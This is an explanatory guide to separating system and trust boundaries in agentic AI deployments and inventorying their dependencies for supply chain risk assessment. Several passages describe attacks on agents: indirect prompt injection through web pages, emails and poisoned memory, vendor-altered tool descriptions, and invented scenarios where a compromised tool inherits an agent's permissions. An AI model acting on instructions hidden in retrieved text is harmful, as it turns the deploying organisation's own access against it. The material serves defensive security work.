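# Telling what is inside and outside an agentic system when assessing supply chain threats

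## What a system boundary and a trust boundary are

An agentic system consists of an AI model that plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools, plus the code, memory and infrastructure around the model. A tool is anything the model can call to get information or to act, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends email. Gariuolo and Ciancaglini, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, contrast such systems with traditional AI, which typically follows predefined rules and static workflows. An agent decides some of its steps while it runs, so the same request can lead to different steps each time.

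Few organisations make every part of an agentic system themselves. A company that deploys an agent in its finance department might write the planning code and own the database, but get the model, the libraries that read spreadsheets and the bank connector from other parties.

In a supply chain attack, an attacker tampers with a component that the target gets from a supplier, instead of breaking into the target directly. The target then installs or loads the altered component, often through a routine update, and the attacker gains whatever access that component has.

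To assess this threat, a security team has to determine what the organisation controls. Several kinds of boundary are used for this. People often use their similar names interchangeably, but the boundaries do not always fall in the same place.

### The parts of an agentic system

In *The Road to Agentic AI*, Ciancaglini, Balduzzi and colleagues sort the components of an agentic system into four layers. Each layer can include third-party components.

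| Layer | What belongs to it | What third parties may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models, training data, memory, logs | Public training datasets, models from public repositories |
| Orchestration | The planning manager and the reasoning engine | Repositories of ready-made agents |
| Agent | The agents and the tools they use | External tools, tool repositories |
| System | User interface, source code, network, cloud platform | Software libraries |

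One of their examples shows how the layers work together. A user types that she wants to travel to San Francisco in June. The user interface, in the system layer, passes her message to the planning manager, the program in the orchestration layer that runs the workflow. The planning manager looks up general knowledge in long-term memory, which serves the whole application. It also looks up her preferences and earlier requests in short-term memory, which the system usually deletes when her session ends. It uses all this to build a prompt, the text that goes to the reasoning engine.

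The reasoning engine runs an AI model, today usually a large language model (LLM), and returns a plan: find flights, find hotels, add up the costs, and sort by cheapest. The planning manager then picks agents for these tasks. An agent, in this narrower sense, is a software unit that completes one task and returns the result. The flight agent calls a tool, which may be embedded or external. An embedded tool runs locally and may be code that the agent has just written. An external tool is a third-party service or database that the agent reaches over the network, perhaps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for offering tools to agents. The results return to the planning manager, which may revise the plan several times before the user sees an answer. For example, if there are no flights in June, it has to change the month.

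Even this small errand may depend on the model's supplier, a flight service, a hotel service and whoever wrote each library in the code. It also brings text from several of them into the prompt. An LLM processes the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text in the same way, as one sequence. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes special markers for keeping these parts apart, but because the model processes them all alike, the markers do not guarantee that it will treat retrieved text only as information. An attacker can therefore hide commands in a web page or document that the agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

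Ciancaglini and colleagues use green in their diagram of the four layers to mark some components as external to the agentic system. They give third-party libraries, public training datasets and external tools as examples, and call the distinction important when reasoning about supply chain threats. As they explain in the rest of the article, developers often have no direct oversight of third-party libraries, tool repositories or external models, and an attacker who reaches one of these can affect any layer. However, they don't give a test for deciding whether a component missing from the diagram is external.

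Trend Micro published the article on July 28, 2025, and parts of it are out of date. The researchers had not yet observed tool and agent repositories in the wild and included them as a forecast. By June 2026, TrendAI, which carries the company's research, listed a study by some of the same people that drew on popular directories of public MCP servers, so catalogues of tools, at least, now exist. The company also sells security products, and the article recommends one or more of them for each layer. This commercial interest is more likely to have influenced the recommendations than the map of components, which describes ordinary software architecture and broadly agrees with Google's account of how agents work.

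### System boundary and authorisation boundary

The system boundary is the line around the components that an organisation builds, operates and is responsible for. The most formal definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for federal agencies. NIST's online glossary entry for *system boundary* refers to *authorisation boundary*, which includes all components of an information system that an authorising official is to authorise for operation and excludes separately authorised systems to which it connects. The authorising official is the senior person who accepts the risk of running the system.

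NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) explains how to draw a system boundary. The boundary encloses people and processes as well as technology, all generally under the same direct management, meaning that one body has budgetary, programmatic or operational authority over them. Organisations have considerable latitude in where they draw the boundary, but the framework warns that one drawn too wide makes risk management needlessly complex, while one drawn too narrow increases the number of systems they must manage separately.

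An agent's outside services fit this scheme fairly well. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, cites NIST's definition of an external service as one that the organisation's system uses but does not include, and that the organisation typically does not control directly. The flight search in the example is such a service. However, a library that engineers have installed on the organisation's own servers is one of the components that the official approves, and on the natural reading of NIST's definition it belongs inside the boundary, regardless of who wrote it. Trend Micro's diagram colours both the library and the flight search as external, apparently because it classifies components by where they come from, whereas NIST classifies them by who runs them and who is responsible for them.

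When a product or service is outside the boundary, the organisation using it and its authorising official are still responsible under the framework for responding to its risks. This applies even if they buy a standard product and have little say over its security.

A separate pair of terms, first-party and third-party, describes only where a component comes from. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with 17 partner organisations on July 29, 2026, distinguishes the two. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. First-party components come from the party that authors the SBOM and must be identifiable as independent, trackable units, while third-party components come from an external source. The same library can therefore be first-party in its maker's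 SBOM and third-party in a customer's. The labels don't indicate where a component runs or what it can reach while running.

### Trust boundary

A trust boundary is a line where an organisation must check the data, code or requests that cross it, because the organisation does not trust both sides equally. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes it as a logical construct that separates areas of a system with different levels of trust. Its examples include the boundaries between the public internet and a private network, between operating system processes (running programs, each with its own memory), and around a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* also lists firewalls and connections to third-party services.

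A crossing is a point where code, data or a request passes over the boundary. At a crossing, the receiving side often needs to authenticate the caller (establish who is calling) and authorise the call (establish whether this caller may make it). It may also have to validate incoming data before trusting it, or block the data altogether.

Practitioners do not quite agree on what a trust boundary is. Threat Modeling Connect's *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?* reports a survey for 2024–2025 in which 72% of organisations used trust boundaries in their threat models, and 64% of people defined one as a grouping of things that share the same level of trust. Strictly speaking, that grouping is a zone, and the boundary is its edge. The difference matters for an agent because a team that thinks in zones can list everything in the trusted zone and never ask what enters it.

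A trust boundary can also run through a single program. In its secure coding guidance for Java, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) treats data that passes between a program and third-party code as crossing a trust boundary, even though both belong to the same application. SEI adds that a component cannot specify how much trust it deserves. Whoever deploys the application has to define the trust boundaries, with the help of a security policy for the whole system.

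This makes a trust boundary a decision, which people can make without carrying it out. In Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, threat modelling specialist Adam Shostack quotes a colleague's account of Microsoft's usage, in which a "security boundary" has come to mean a trust boundary that the company has robustly defended over a long period. Shostack dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. He would prefer companies to commit to the trust boundaries they define, and publicly abandon any that turn out to be no good. His example is User Account Control, the Windows feature that prompts the user before a program gains administrator rights. Microsoft stopped treating it as a boundary before release, because an internal team had shown that nobody could defend it, but kept the feature because it still steered programs away from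 running with full rights.

### Where the lines part

The system boundary and the trust boundary often coincide, which is probably why people treat them as one. The flight search, for example, comes from a third party, runs on that party's computers outside the system boundary, and exchanges data with the agent over a network connection where the organisation can place checks. The service is outside the boundary whichever definition a reviewer uses.

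A library that reads PDF invoices is harder to place. Once a developer adds a line to the agent's code to import it, the library normally runs in the agent's own process, with the same memory, files and passwords as the code that the organisation wrote. It is a third-party component by CISA's definition and external in Trend Micro's diagram, but an ordinary import does not separate it from the agent. A separate process or a container, both on Microsoft's list of separations, would do that. SEI advises running third-party code in its own trusted domain, meaning with its own limited set of permissions, but somebody has to set that up. Until they do, a dashed line around the library on a diagram will not stop it from reading a password. Microsoft says that design teams should challenge the assumption that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code, and an organisation that imports a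 library may have no protection if that assumption is wrong.

Memory has the opposite mismatch. The organisation owns, operates and is responsible for the database, so the store is inside the system boundary on any reading, but its contents may not be trustworthy. Suppose the agent reads an email from a supplier and saves a summary. If the email contained a hidden instruction, the summary may preserve it, and the planning manager may fetch the summary a week later and put it in a prompt for an unrelated task.

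Google warns that malicious data in an agent's memory leads to persistent attacks. Ciancaglini and colleagues add that poisoned long-term memory can alter the behaviour of the whole application, whereas poisoned short-term memory affects one user's session. In their examples, an intruder gets into the database through a misconfiguration or a data store exposed to the internet. The supplier's email can poison memory without an intruder getting into the database, because the agent itself writes to memory. A trust boundary therefore has to run between the organisation's own memory and its own model, even though neither is a third-party component.

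The word "external" adds to the confusion because writers use it relative to different things. Google groups memory, tools and retrieved content as external components on which an agent relies, apparently meaning external to the model's reasoning. Trend Micro's researchers use the word in two senses. They describe memory as external storage that works alongside the AI model, but they place it in the system's data layer. Their examples of components external to the system itself are third-party libraries, public training datasets and external tools. A reviewer who takes "external to the model" to mean "external to the system" will wrongly place memory outside the system.

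A component described as "external to the system" may still be inside the trust boundary, because "external" may mean only that someone else made it. Whether it is outside the trust boundary depends on where it runs, what it can reach and what checks its output has to pass, and someone has to establish each of these for the deployment being assessed.

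## Listing everything an agentic system depends on

Before a team can establish where a component runs and what it can reach, the team has to know that the component exists. The team therefore maps the system, listing everything the system uses and showing which components depend on which. For ordinary software, teams usually do this with a tool that scans the source code and writes a software bill of materials (SBOM). An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, prompts, connected tools and skills. Many of these components never appear in the source code. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task.

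The team also has to decide what counts as a component. According to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), no earlier research had addressed this, although nobody can properly judge an SBOM tool without an answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, traced some of the disagreement between tools to the SBOM standards, which don't make clear whether a list should include transitive dependencies, the components that a system relies on only because another component relies on them. For an agent, it is safer to define a component broadly, as any separately identifiable part that the system uses, whether code, a model, a dataset, a tool, a prompt, a skill or a service.

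### How to make the map

The map should start from the agents that are running rather than from the code repository, which may contain agents that nobody deployed and will not show those that an employee set up on a laptop or through a vendor's settings page. Better places to look are the cloud platform, the system that issues accounts and keys, and the bills from model providers. For each agent, the team notes who is responsible for it, where it runs and which accounts it uses. If the finance agent runs both in production and on an analyst's laptop, these are two deployments, which may have different tools connected.

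The next items to list are the dependencies that developers have declared. A manifest names the libraries a program needs. A lockfile records the exact version of each library selected by the package manager, the program that downloads them. A manifest alone often leaves the version open, so two installations a week apart can produce different software. In a reference set of Python projects built by Wang and colleagues, 74.4% of the packages had no explicit version.

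Manifests also miss some libraries, because Python lets a program import any installed library. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined 9,575 Python library entries that had no version in GitHub-generated SBOMs. The project's main manifest named the library without a version in 62% of cases and did not list it in the other 38%. Some of the unlisted libraries may have been in another file or come in through another library, and GitHub may have found others only by reading the import statements in the code.

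The team then adds the dependencies that package managers do not track. Model names are usually in configuration files or the provider's account pages. The agent's connection settings list its tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent, often through MCP. Datasets may appear only in training records or in the index that the agent searches. Prompts can be in code, a configuration file or a vendor's web console. The team can identify hosted services from network rules and stored API keys.

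Skills are easy to miss because installing one may just mean copying a folder. According to *@skills* (2026), a community-built installer supports 75 agents, which together use 54 different project folders for the same skill format. An inventory script written for one product can therefore overlook skills in another. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a plugin can bundle skills with MCP servers and hooks, so a single installation may add several components. Cursor, another coding tool, lists plugins, skills and MCP servers as separate categories.

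The entry for a tool server needs more than a package name and a version. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that the server also gives the agent tool names, natural-language descriptions and parameter lists, all of which affect what the agent decides to do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would also record the system prompt's hash when it loads, the initial contents of memory and the connected tool servers. The specification is conceptual, but a team can add the same entries to its own map.

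Resolving transitive dependencies means following each component to the components it depends on. The library that reads PDF invoices may need an image decoder, which may need a compression library. Package managers can do this. To build reference lists for their study, Bhuiyan and colleagues installed each Python project in a fresh environment and listed every package that was installed. For Java they used the build tool to print the full dependency tree, and for JavaScript they read the lockfile. A company can use the same methods, but a fresh installation may pick up newer versions than the ones in production, so it should print the list from the container image it deployed.

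Other components have dependencies too. A model may be based on an earlier model, and a tool server may pass every request on to its supplier's hosted service. If a supplier will not disclose a component's dependencies, the map should mark them as unknown so that nobody assumes the component has none.

Finally, the team compares the list with what running agents load and contact. It can record the libraries in the agent's process, hash the prompt and skill files, save the tool descriptions that each server sends, and log network destinations and the model name that the provider returns. If an agent contacts an address that isn't on the list, the team has found either a component it missed or an intrusion. If a component's version differs from the one listed, it changed without anyone updating the list. A listed component that never loads is harder to interpret, because the agent may need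 it only rarely, such as at the end of the financial year. The team still needs the list because an agent can choose tools while it works, so a week of observation cannot show everything it might use.

### The general SBOM baseline of July 2026

In July 2026, CISA and its partners published the minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM). These elements cover the data in an SBOM and the practices around it, and they apply to all software, including AI software. The two widely used SBOM formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation proposed, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used, interoperable format that machines can process.

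One new element is the component hash. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different value. A team can compare the hash in the SBOM with the hash of the file on its own server to tell whether it is running the listed component. A match shows that the file is the same, but not that the component is safe. CISA asks for the hash of the executable file and the name of the algorithm, or "unknown" if the SBOM's author has no access to the file.

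The generation context, also new, records whether someone made the list before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into something that can run. A list made from source code shows the components the developers requested, while one made from the finished container shows the components it actually contains. Either list may omit a tool server that someone connected later. CISA allows more specific labels, so a team could label a list made from a running agent "runtime".

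Under the coverage element, an SBOM should include all the components that make up the software and their transitive dependencies, not only the top-level dependencies expected in the 2021 version. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is not listed. However, an SBOM may leave out non-code files, although it may include configuration files that matter for security. The exception for non-code files is serious for an agent because a prompt, or a skill that consists only of written instructions, is arguably a non-code file, and changing it can change what the agent does with its permissions.

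Where information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld, so that the recipient knows what to do next. If a supplier is withholding the list of libraries in its email service, the customer can ask for it or make it a condition of the contract. If the supplier does not have the list either, the customer learns that the supplier does not know what its own service depends on.

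CISA is less definite about software as a service (SaaS), which the supplier runs on its own or rented computers and the customer uses over the network. The producer and the operator of such software share responsibility for its security, which may limit some uses of an SBOM. The software also changes so often that sending a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both sides. CISA suggests that suppliers could offer snapshots through an API, and notes that SaaS systems usually have a precise specification of what they deploy in each container. It leaves any additional SBOM elements for later work. A company whose agent uses a hosted model and a hosted flight search therefore has little official guidance on how often to expect an SBOM or how detailed it should be.

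### The G7 baseline for AI systems

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, which adds models, datasets and data flows to an ordinary SBOM. These elements supplement the general SBOM elements and form seven clusters.

| Cluster | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the SBOM, when, in which format and with which tool |
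| System level properties | The system's components, producer, version, data flows and intended use |
| Models | Each model's identity, version, hash, description, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | Each dataset's identity, content, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | Security controls, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
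| Key performance indicators | Security measurements and operational figures such as uptime |

System data flow is the most useful element for drawing a trust boundary. It describes how data moves between components, from source to destination. The working group's examples include the APIs of external services, the protocols agents use to communicate with each other, and two-way exchanges with outside services such as web search. Unlike an ordinary list of libraries, this element would show that the finance agent sends invoice text to the model provider and that text from suppliers' emails enters the prompt.

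Model lineage is part of the model description, not a separate element. It covers the earlier model that a producer fine-tuned (trained further) or distilled (used to train a new model), and any known models derived from the one in use. When someone finds a fault in a widely used base model, a team can use lineage to identify which of its agents may be affected.

The model hash identifies the exact file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A company can compute the hash of a model it has downloaded, but not of a closed model it uses over the network, because it has no access to the weights. For closed models, the proposed Agent Bill of Materials would instead use a certificate from the provider that ties the model's name to a specific version of the API. Without something like this, the customer has to rely on the provider's version name.

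Dataset provenance covers the data's source, its creator and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. If the data is synthetic, the entry should include the method that produced it. A name and a download address identify a dataset but don't show who could have put false or malicious examples into it.

The working group also considered an element for a system's degree of autonomy, which could have helped users assess the impact of a compromise. It left this out, partly because jurisdictions may address autonomy differently. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, said in its May 13 announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), that the guidance is likely to change as AI develops.

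### What is voluntary and what the law requires

Both sets of minimum elements are voluntary. CISA states that its elements create no new requirements, and the G7 working group describes its own as not mandatory. A customer can still make them binding by writing them into a supplier's contract. CISA advises organisations to address SBOM practices explicitly in any contract that includes a request for an SBOM.

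The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and, as CISA summarises it, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in the technical documentation. CISA cautions that not every software producer is a manufacturer in the EU's sense, so a company that sells an agent in the EU needs to check the Act itself to establish whether it is one. Following CISA's elements would not settle this, because they are not an interpretation of EU law.

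### Three fields to add

Neither baseline has a field for who can change a component without the organisation's approval. The producer's name only partly identifies these people. A maintainer may be able to publish an update that the agent installs automatically, and any employee with access to a shared folder may be able to edit a skill stored there.

The G7's security cluster can cover access controls, but it also doesn't require a list of the credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, that each component can use. Such a list has to include credentials that a component can take from its surroundings, as the PDF library can when it runs in the agent's process.

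Both documents include a field for the version, but neither has one for when that version is set. It may be set at the build, at installation, each time the agent starts, or on every call to a hosted service. The later it is set, the less a review before deployment can establish. These three fields also provide much of the evidence for deciding whether a component is inside or outside the trust boundary.

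Suppose the finance agent sends payment reminders through MailBridge, an imaginary tool server from an imaginary vendor called Northpost. MailBridge runs in a container on the company's server and passes each message to Northpost's hosted mail service. A full record might look like this, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | MailBridge 2.4.1 | General SBOM |
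| Producer | Northpost | General SBOM |
| Identifier | Package URL of the container image | General SBOM |
| Hash and algorithm | 9f2c…e41a, SHA-256, container image only | General SBOM |
| Licence | Proprietary, under customer agreement | General SBOM |
| Dependencies | 63 libraries (Northpost's SBOM linked); hosted mail service (separate record) | General SBOM |
| Generation context | After build, then checked against the running container | General SBOM |
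| SBOM author, tool and time | Platform team; scanner name and version; September 16, 2026, 15:00 UTC | General SBOM |
| Unknown | Current version of the hosted mail service | General SBOM |
| Withheld | Libraries inside the hosted mail service | General SBOM |
| Data flow | Out: recipients, message text, attachments. In: delivery status, text of replies | SBOM for AI |
| Tools offered to the model | Send email, search inbox; hash of descriptions 51b0…c7d2 | Added |
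| Who can change it without approval | Northpost can change the hosted service and the tool descriptions, but not the deployed image | Added |
| Credentials it can use | Token to read and send mail from the payments mailbox | Added |
| When its version is settled | Image: at deployment. Tool descriptions: at each start. Hosted service: at each call | Added |
| Used by | Finance agent, since September 14; collections agent, September 11–16 | Added |
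| Owner and last check | Finance systems team; September 16, 2026 | Added |

The image's fixed hash does not give the company full control over which version of MailBridge it runs, because MailBridge fetches its tool descriptions from Northpost whenever it starts. Northpost, or someone who has broken into its systems, could change the text that the model reads without changing the image. Readers can see this in the record only because it gives a separate settling time for each part. The record also lists the component's reach, meaning the credentials, data and actions that an attacker would gain by controlling it. In this example, the attacker could read customers' replies and send them new bank details from a genuine company address.

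A scanner can fill in many of the general fields. A person has to fill in the added ones by checking the access settings, the key store and the server's start-up behaviour.

### How accurate the generated lists are

Two studies from 2026 do not support CISA's claim that better technology now allows recipients to expect accurate SBOM data. CISA makes this claim when explaining the changes from the 2021 version.

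Bhuiyan and colleagues tested four widely used SBOM generators on 200 popular open-source projects in each of three languages. They compared each SBOM with the components that the language's own tools reported. The table gives the average recall, the share of real components that the generator found.

| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
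| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The best generator for Python still missed about a third of the components, and only 44.4% of those it listed were in the reference list (its precision). It gave the right version for 69.8% of the components it correctly identified. The JavaScript results probably overstate the accuracy of tools that read lockfiles, such as GitHub's, because the researchers chose only projects with a lockfile and treated it as the truth. This is a good reason for companies to keep lockfiles.

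Wang and colleagues ran six generators on 3,287 projects and found even less agreement. On average, two tools agreed on between 7.84% and 12.77% of packages, depending on the language. These averages include some very poor performers. In the Python accuracy test, half of the SBOMs that ScanCode generated listed only the project itself, and the other half listed only ScanCode. Some pairs did much better. Syft and cdxgen, for example, agreed on 63.9% of Java packages. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with newer versions a year later, in October 2025, average agreement had not improved.

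A tool that uses GitHub's dependency data had the best recall in their Python test, at 58.5%, but it produced usable SBOMs for only 36 projects. Microsoft's tool found 24.38% of components, far below its result in the other study. The two teams built their reference lists differently, so the difference doesn't show that the tool improved. A single accuracy figure from a vendor therefore means little without the method used to measure it. Neither study looked specifically at agentic systems.

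An attacker may also be able to exploit these errors. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites research showing that generators relying on metadata files are vulnerable to "parser confusion". An attacker writes a file that the generator and the package manager read differently, which could let the attacker manipulate what appears in the SBOM. This is another reason to compare the list with the running system.

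For AI components, most of the available evidence concerns completeness. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used OWASP's generator to make SBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and 20 of those points were for basic fields that every SBOM had. Only 39.35% had any information about datasets. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 SBOMs (0.22%) had one with more than placeholder text. The generator may have caused some of the gaps, since it can overlook information on a model's page. The study did not check whether the information was true.

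*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes an earlier trial at a large software company in which automated queries and web scraping filled 40% of the fields for third-party models. A team that wants the lineage and dataset provenance in the G7 elements will therefore probably have to ask suppliers for much of it and record many fields as unknown.

### Keeping the map current

A map can be out of date within hours, because an agent can change without a new build. CISA calls for a new SBOM with each build or release, and a revised one when the author finds an error or learns more about a component. For an agentic system, a team should also update the map when:

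- a provider replaces or retires a model;
- the hash of a prompt, skill or tool description changes;
- someone connects a tool server or hosted service, or gives an existing one new permissions;
- a component gets a new owner or maintainer;
- a running agent loads or contacts something that is not on the map.

Upgrading the SBOM generator should also be a trigger. When Wang and colleagues compared each tool with its own version from a year earlier, the two versions' results matched for only 47% to 53% of packages on average, depending on the language. A library that disappears from the list after an upgrade may therefore still be in the system. A team can run the old and new versions on the same build to separate real changes from changes in the tool, and it should keep the tool's name and version with every SBOM.

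A good way to test a map is to look up which agents ran a given version between two dates. Suppose Northpost announces on October 2 that an attacker inserted malicious code into MailBridge 2.4.1, and that customers who ran it between September 10 and 18 should replace their credentials. By then the finance agent has moved to 2.4.3, and the company has shut down the collections agent. A map of only the current state would show neither version 2.4.1 nor the collections agent. The sample record shows both because the team keeps start and end dates and does not overwrite old entries. It also shows which mailbox token to replace.

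These dates are reliable only if they come from the running system. An approval ticket shows when someone meant to install a version, but the server may not have restarted until days later. The team needs to log the version or hash at each start, along with the name of the agent and the deployment, and keep these logs for as long as it may need to investigate.

Hosted services are harder to trace by version. The company's logs can show which agents called Northpost's mail service on September 12, but not which version handled the calls, unless Northpost included the version in its replies. If the supplier can't identify the version either, it is safest to treat every agent that called the service during the period as affected. A reviewer can try the test before an incident by choosing a library, a model and a hosted service from the previous quarter and asking the team to name the agents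 that used a given version of each.

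## Deciding whether a component is inside or outside

A complete map lists what an agent depends on, but someone still has to decide how far to trust each component. Official guidance provides parts of an answer but no single test. The four questions below combine that guidance, though no agency has endorsed them as a set. The answers determine which side of the trust boundary a component is on, but they don't change the system boundary, which depends on who runs the component and is responsible for it.

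### Four questions

1. Who can change the component or its content without our approval?
2. What authority does it run with?
3. When does its version or content become fixed?
4. Does the system execute its output as code, or does the model read it as text?

"Our approval" means approval by the people responsible for the agent, which for the finance agent is the finance systems team. The answer should cover anyone who can change the component or what passes through it. The company may control all of a web search tool's code, but anybody with a website can change what the tool returns.

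Authority covers everything the component can use, whether or not it needs it, and so determines the component's reach.

When a team can check a component depends on when the component becomes fixed. If the supplier can change it between calls, the team has to check each response or the actions that follow.

How the system uses a component's output determines what kind of check can work. Code can do whatever its process has permission to do, so the team has to restrict those permissions before running it. This applies to libraries too, since the system executes their code. Text is harder to check because the model may follow an instruction hidden in it, so the team has to limit what the agent can do after reading it. Some output is neither, such as an exchange rate that a tool returns to ordinary software that accepts only a number within a plausible range. An attacker can falsify the rate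 but cannot add an instruction. Teams should reduce a tool's output to this form where they can.

### The default rule and the admission of copies

By default, a component is outside the trust boundary if another party can change it without approval. The main argument for this default is that a team can examine the current version but not versions that don't exist yet. A team that lets an agent accept updates automatically is trusting every future release, including any that an attacker publishes under the supplier's name.

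A team that wrongly places a component outside the system will do unnecessary checks, and someone will probably complain about the delay. Wrongly placing a component inside is harder to notice, because nothing looks wrong until an attack.

The team can then bring a particular copy inside. It chooses an exact version, examines it, stores it in a repository that the organisation controls, and sets the agent to refuse any file with a different hash. The supplier can no longer change that copy, so the question about unapproved changes now has a different answer. The source it came from and the next version stay outside. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, supports treating updates this way. It notes that an upgrade can make a secure system insecure, and calls for the same rigour with changes as with the original development.

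One product may need several decisions. The team could admit the container image of MailBridge 2.4.1, because its hash is fixed at deployment. The tool descriptions that MailBridge fetches at each start would stay outside, as would Northpost's hosted mail service. The team should also record which use each admission covers. If it admitted a PDF library for an agent that reads public brochures, it would have to reassess the library before the finance agent used it.

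A component can pass every check and still be unsafe. If an attacker broke into the maker's build system, the malicious file will still match the published hash. A vulnerability scan finds only flaws that someone has reported. A component can behave normally during testing and then behave differently on a certain date or when it receives a certain input. None of these checks covers code that the component downloads after the team has approved it. Whoever admits a copy therefore accepts the remaining risk, and should record their name and a review date.

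### The joint guidance on agentic AI

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, has a short passage on third-party components. It lists four ways in which they create risk:

- attackers publish malicious tools or agents under legitimate or similar names, a practice known as squatting;
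- developers introduce vulnerabilities through configuration errors or insecure components;
- users or systems send requests to the wrong place;
- tools and agents load new packages while they run, which exposes the system to untrusted code.

The agencies add that the harm from a compromised component depends on its trust level and permissions, and that the compromise can be very hard to detect because agentic systems are not very transparent.

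Two of their scenarios show why a team should ask about a component's authority separately from its purpose. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and can modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's own identity. In the other, a company connects a third-party scheduling component to a customer support agent without properly reviewing its privileges. The agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who controls the component can use sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Both scenarios are invented, so they illustrate the mechanism but aren't evidence of how often it occurs.

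The agencies recommend verifying that each third-party component comes from a trusted source and is up to date before it enters the system. They also recommend a registry of trusted components, and an allow list of tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies as secure. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and the system should automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In an appendix, the agencies advise using only components that the owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts.

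This advice fits the default rule but leaves two gaps. The agencies do not define a trusted source, so a team could follow the advice as written by downloading from a well-known site. They also ask for components that are both current and verified, but a team cannot have verified a new release on the day it appears. The team can keep using the verified version while it checks the new one, and set a much shorter deadline for that check when the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

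The guidance does not have the force of law, but it may influence what regulators come to expect, according to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

### External services under SA-9

When another organisation runs the component, there may be no copy to admit. Under SA-9, the control for external services in NIST's catalogue, the customer requires the provider to meet the customer's security and privacy requirements, documents who oversees the service and what its users are responsible for, and continually monitors the provider's compliance. The customer also records its reasons for trusting the provider so that it can monitor the relationship.

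NIST wrote SA-9 for external services in general, and some of its optional enhancements fit a hosted model poorly. One gives the customer exclusive control of the encryption keys, so that the provider's staff cannot read the data. This works for stored backups, but a hosted model ordinarily has to receive readable text to process it. Another lets the customer check the integrity of information stored with the provider. That would cover documents the customer has uploaded, but not the model itself.

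NIST also warns that a provider's interests may differ from the customer's. It suggests examining ownership records, requiring background checks on some of the provider's staff, and visiting its facilities unannounced. A government department might manage this, but a small company buying access to a large provider's model almost certainly could not. NIST accepts that trust sometimes depends on how much control the customer can exert, which the contract determines. A customer on standard terms has little control, so it must rely more on limiting what it sends and what the agent may do with the reply.

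NIST may publish more specific advice. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on October 20, 2026, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed uses for tailored sets of controls. (The name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) The only draft outline on the page is for predictive AI, so for now teams have to adapt SA-9 to agents on their own.

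### Hard cases

The table applies the four questions to six components that teams are likely to find difficult.

| Component | Who can change it unapproved | Authority | When it becomes fixed | Use of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model API | The provider | None of its own, but the agent acts on its choices | At each call | Text, including requests to use tools |
| Forked library | No outsider, if every build uses the fork | That of the agent's process | At the build | Code |
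| Another department's tool server | That department | Its own credentials and any the agent passes to it | At each call | Text |
| Code the agent writes | Anyone whose text reaches the prompt | That of the process that runs it | Just before it runs | Code |
| Memory holding web text | Anyone whose page the agent saves | None of its own, but it can steer the agent | When the agent saves it | Text |
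| Vendor's complete agent | The vendor and its suppliers | Every account the company connects | At each call | Text, and actions it takes directly |

A hosted model stays outside, because the company has no copy to examine or pin. The agent must still act on the model's choices to do anything, so the check belongs between the model and the tools, in ordinary software that compares each proposed action with a list of permitted ones. For example, the check might let the finance agent send reminders to addresses already in the customer database and pass every other message to a person. NIST calls such a gatekeeper a reference monitor and requires that nobody can tamper with it, that every request goes through it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. A second language model asked to approve the first one's actions would not meet the last requirement.

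A fork is a copy of a library's source code that the company maintains itself. The team can treat it as inside once they have reviewed it and pinned the versions of the libraries it depends on. The original project remains outside, and every change the company takes from it crosses the boundary. If a script merges those changes automatically, the original maintainers can still alter what the agent runs, so the fork provides no added protection. The company also becomes responsible for noticing and applying security fixes.

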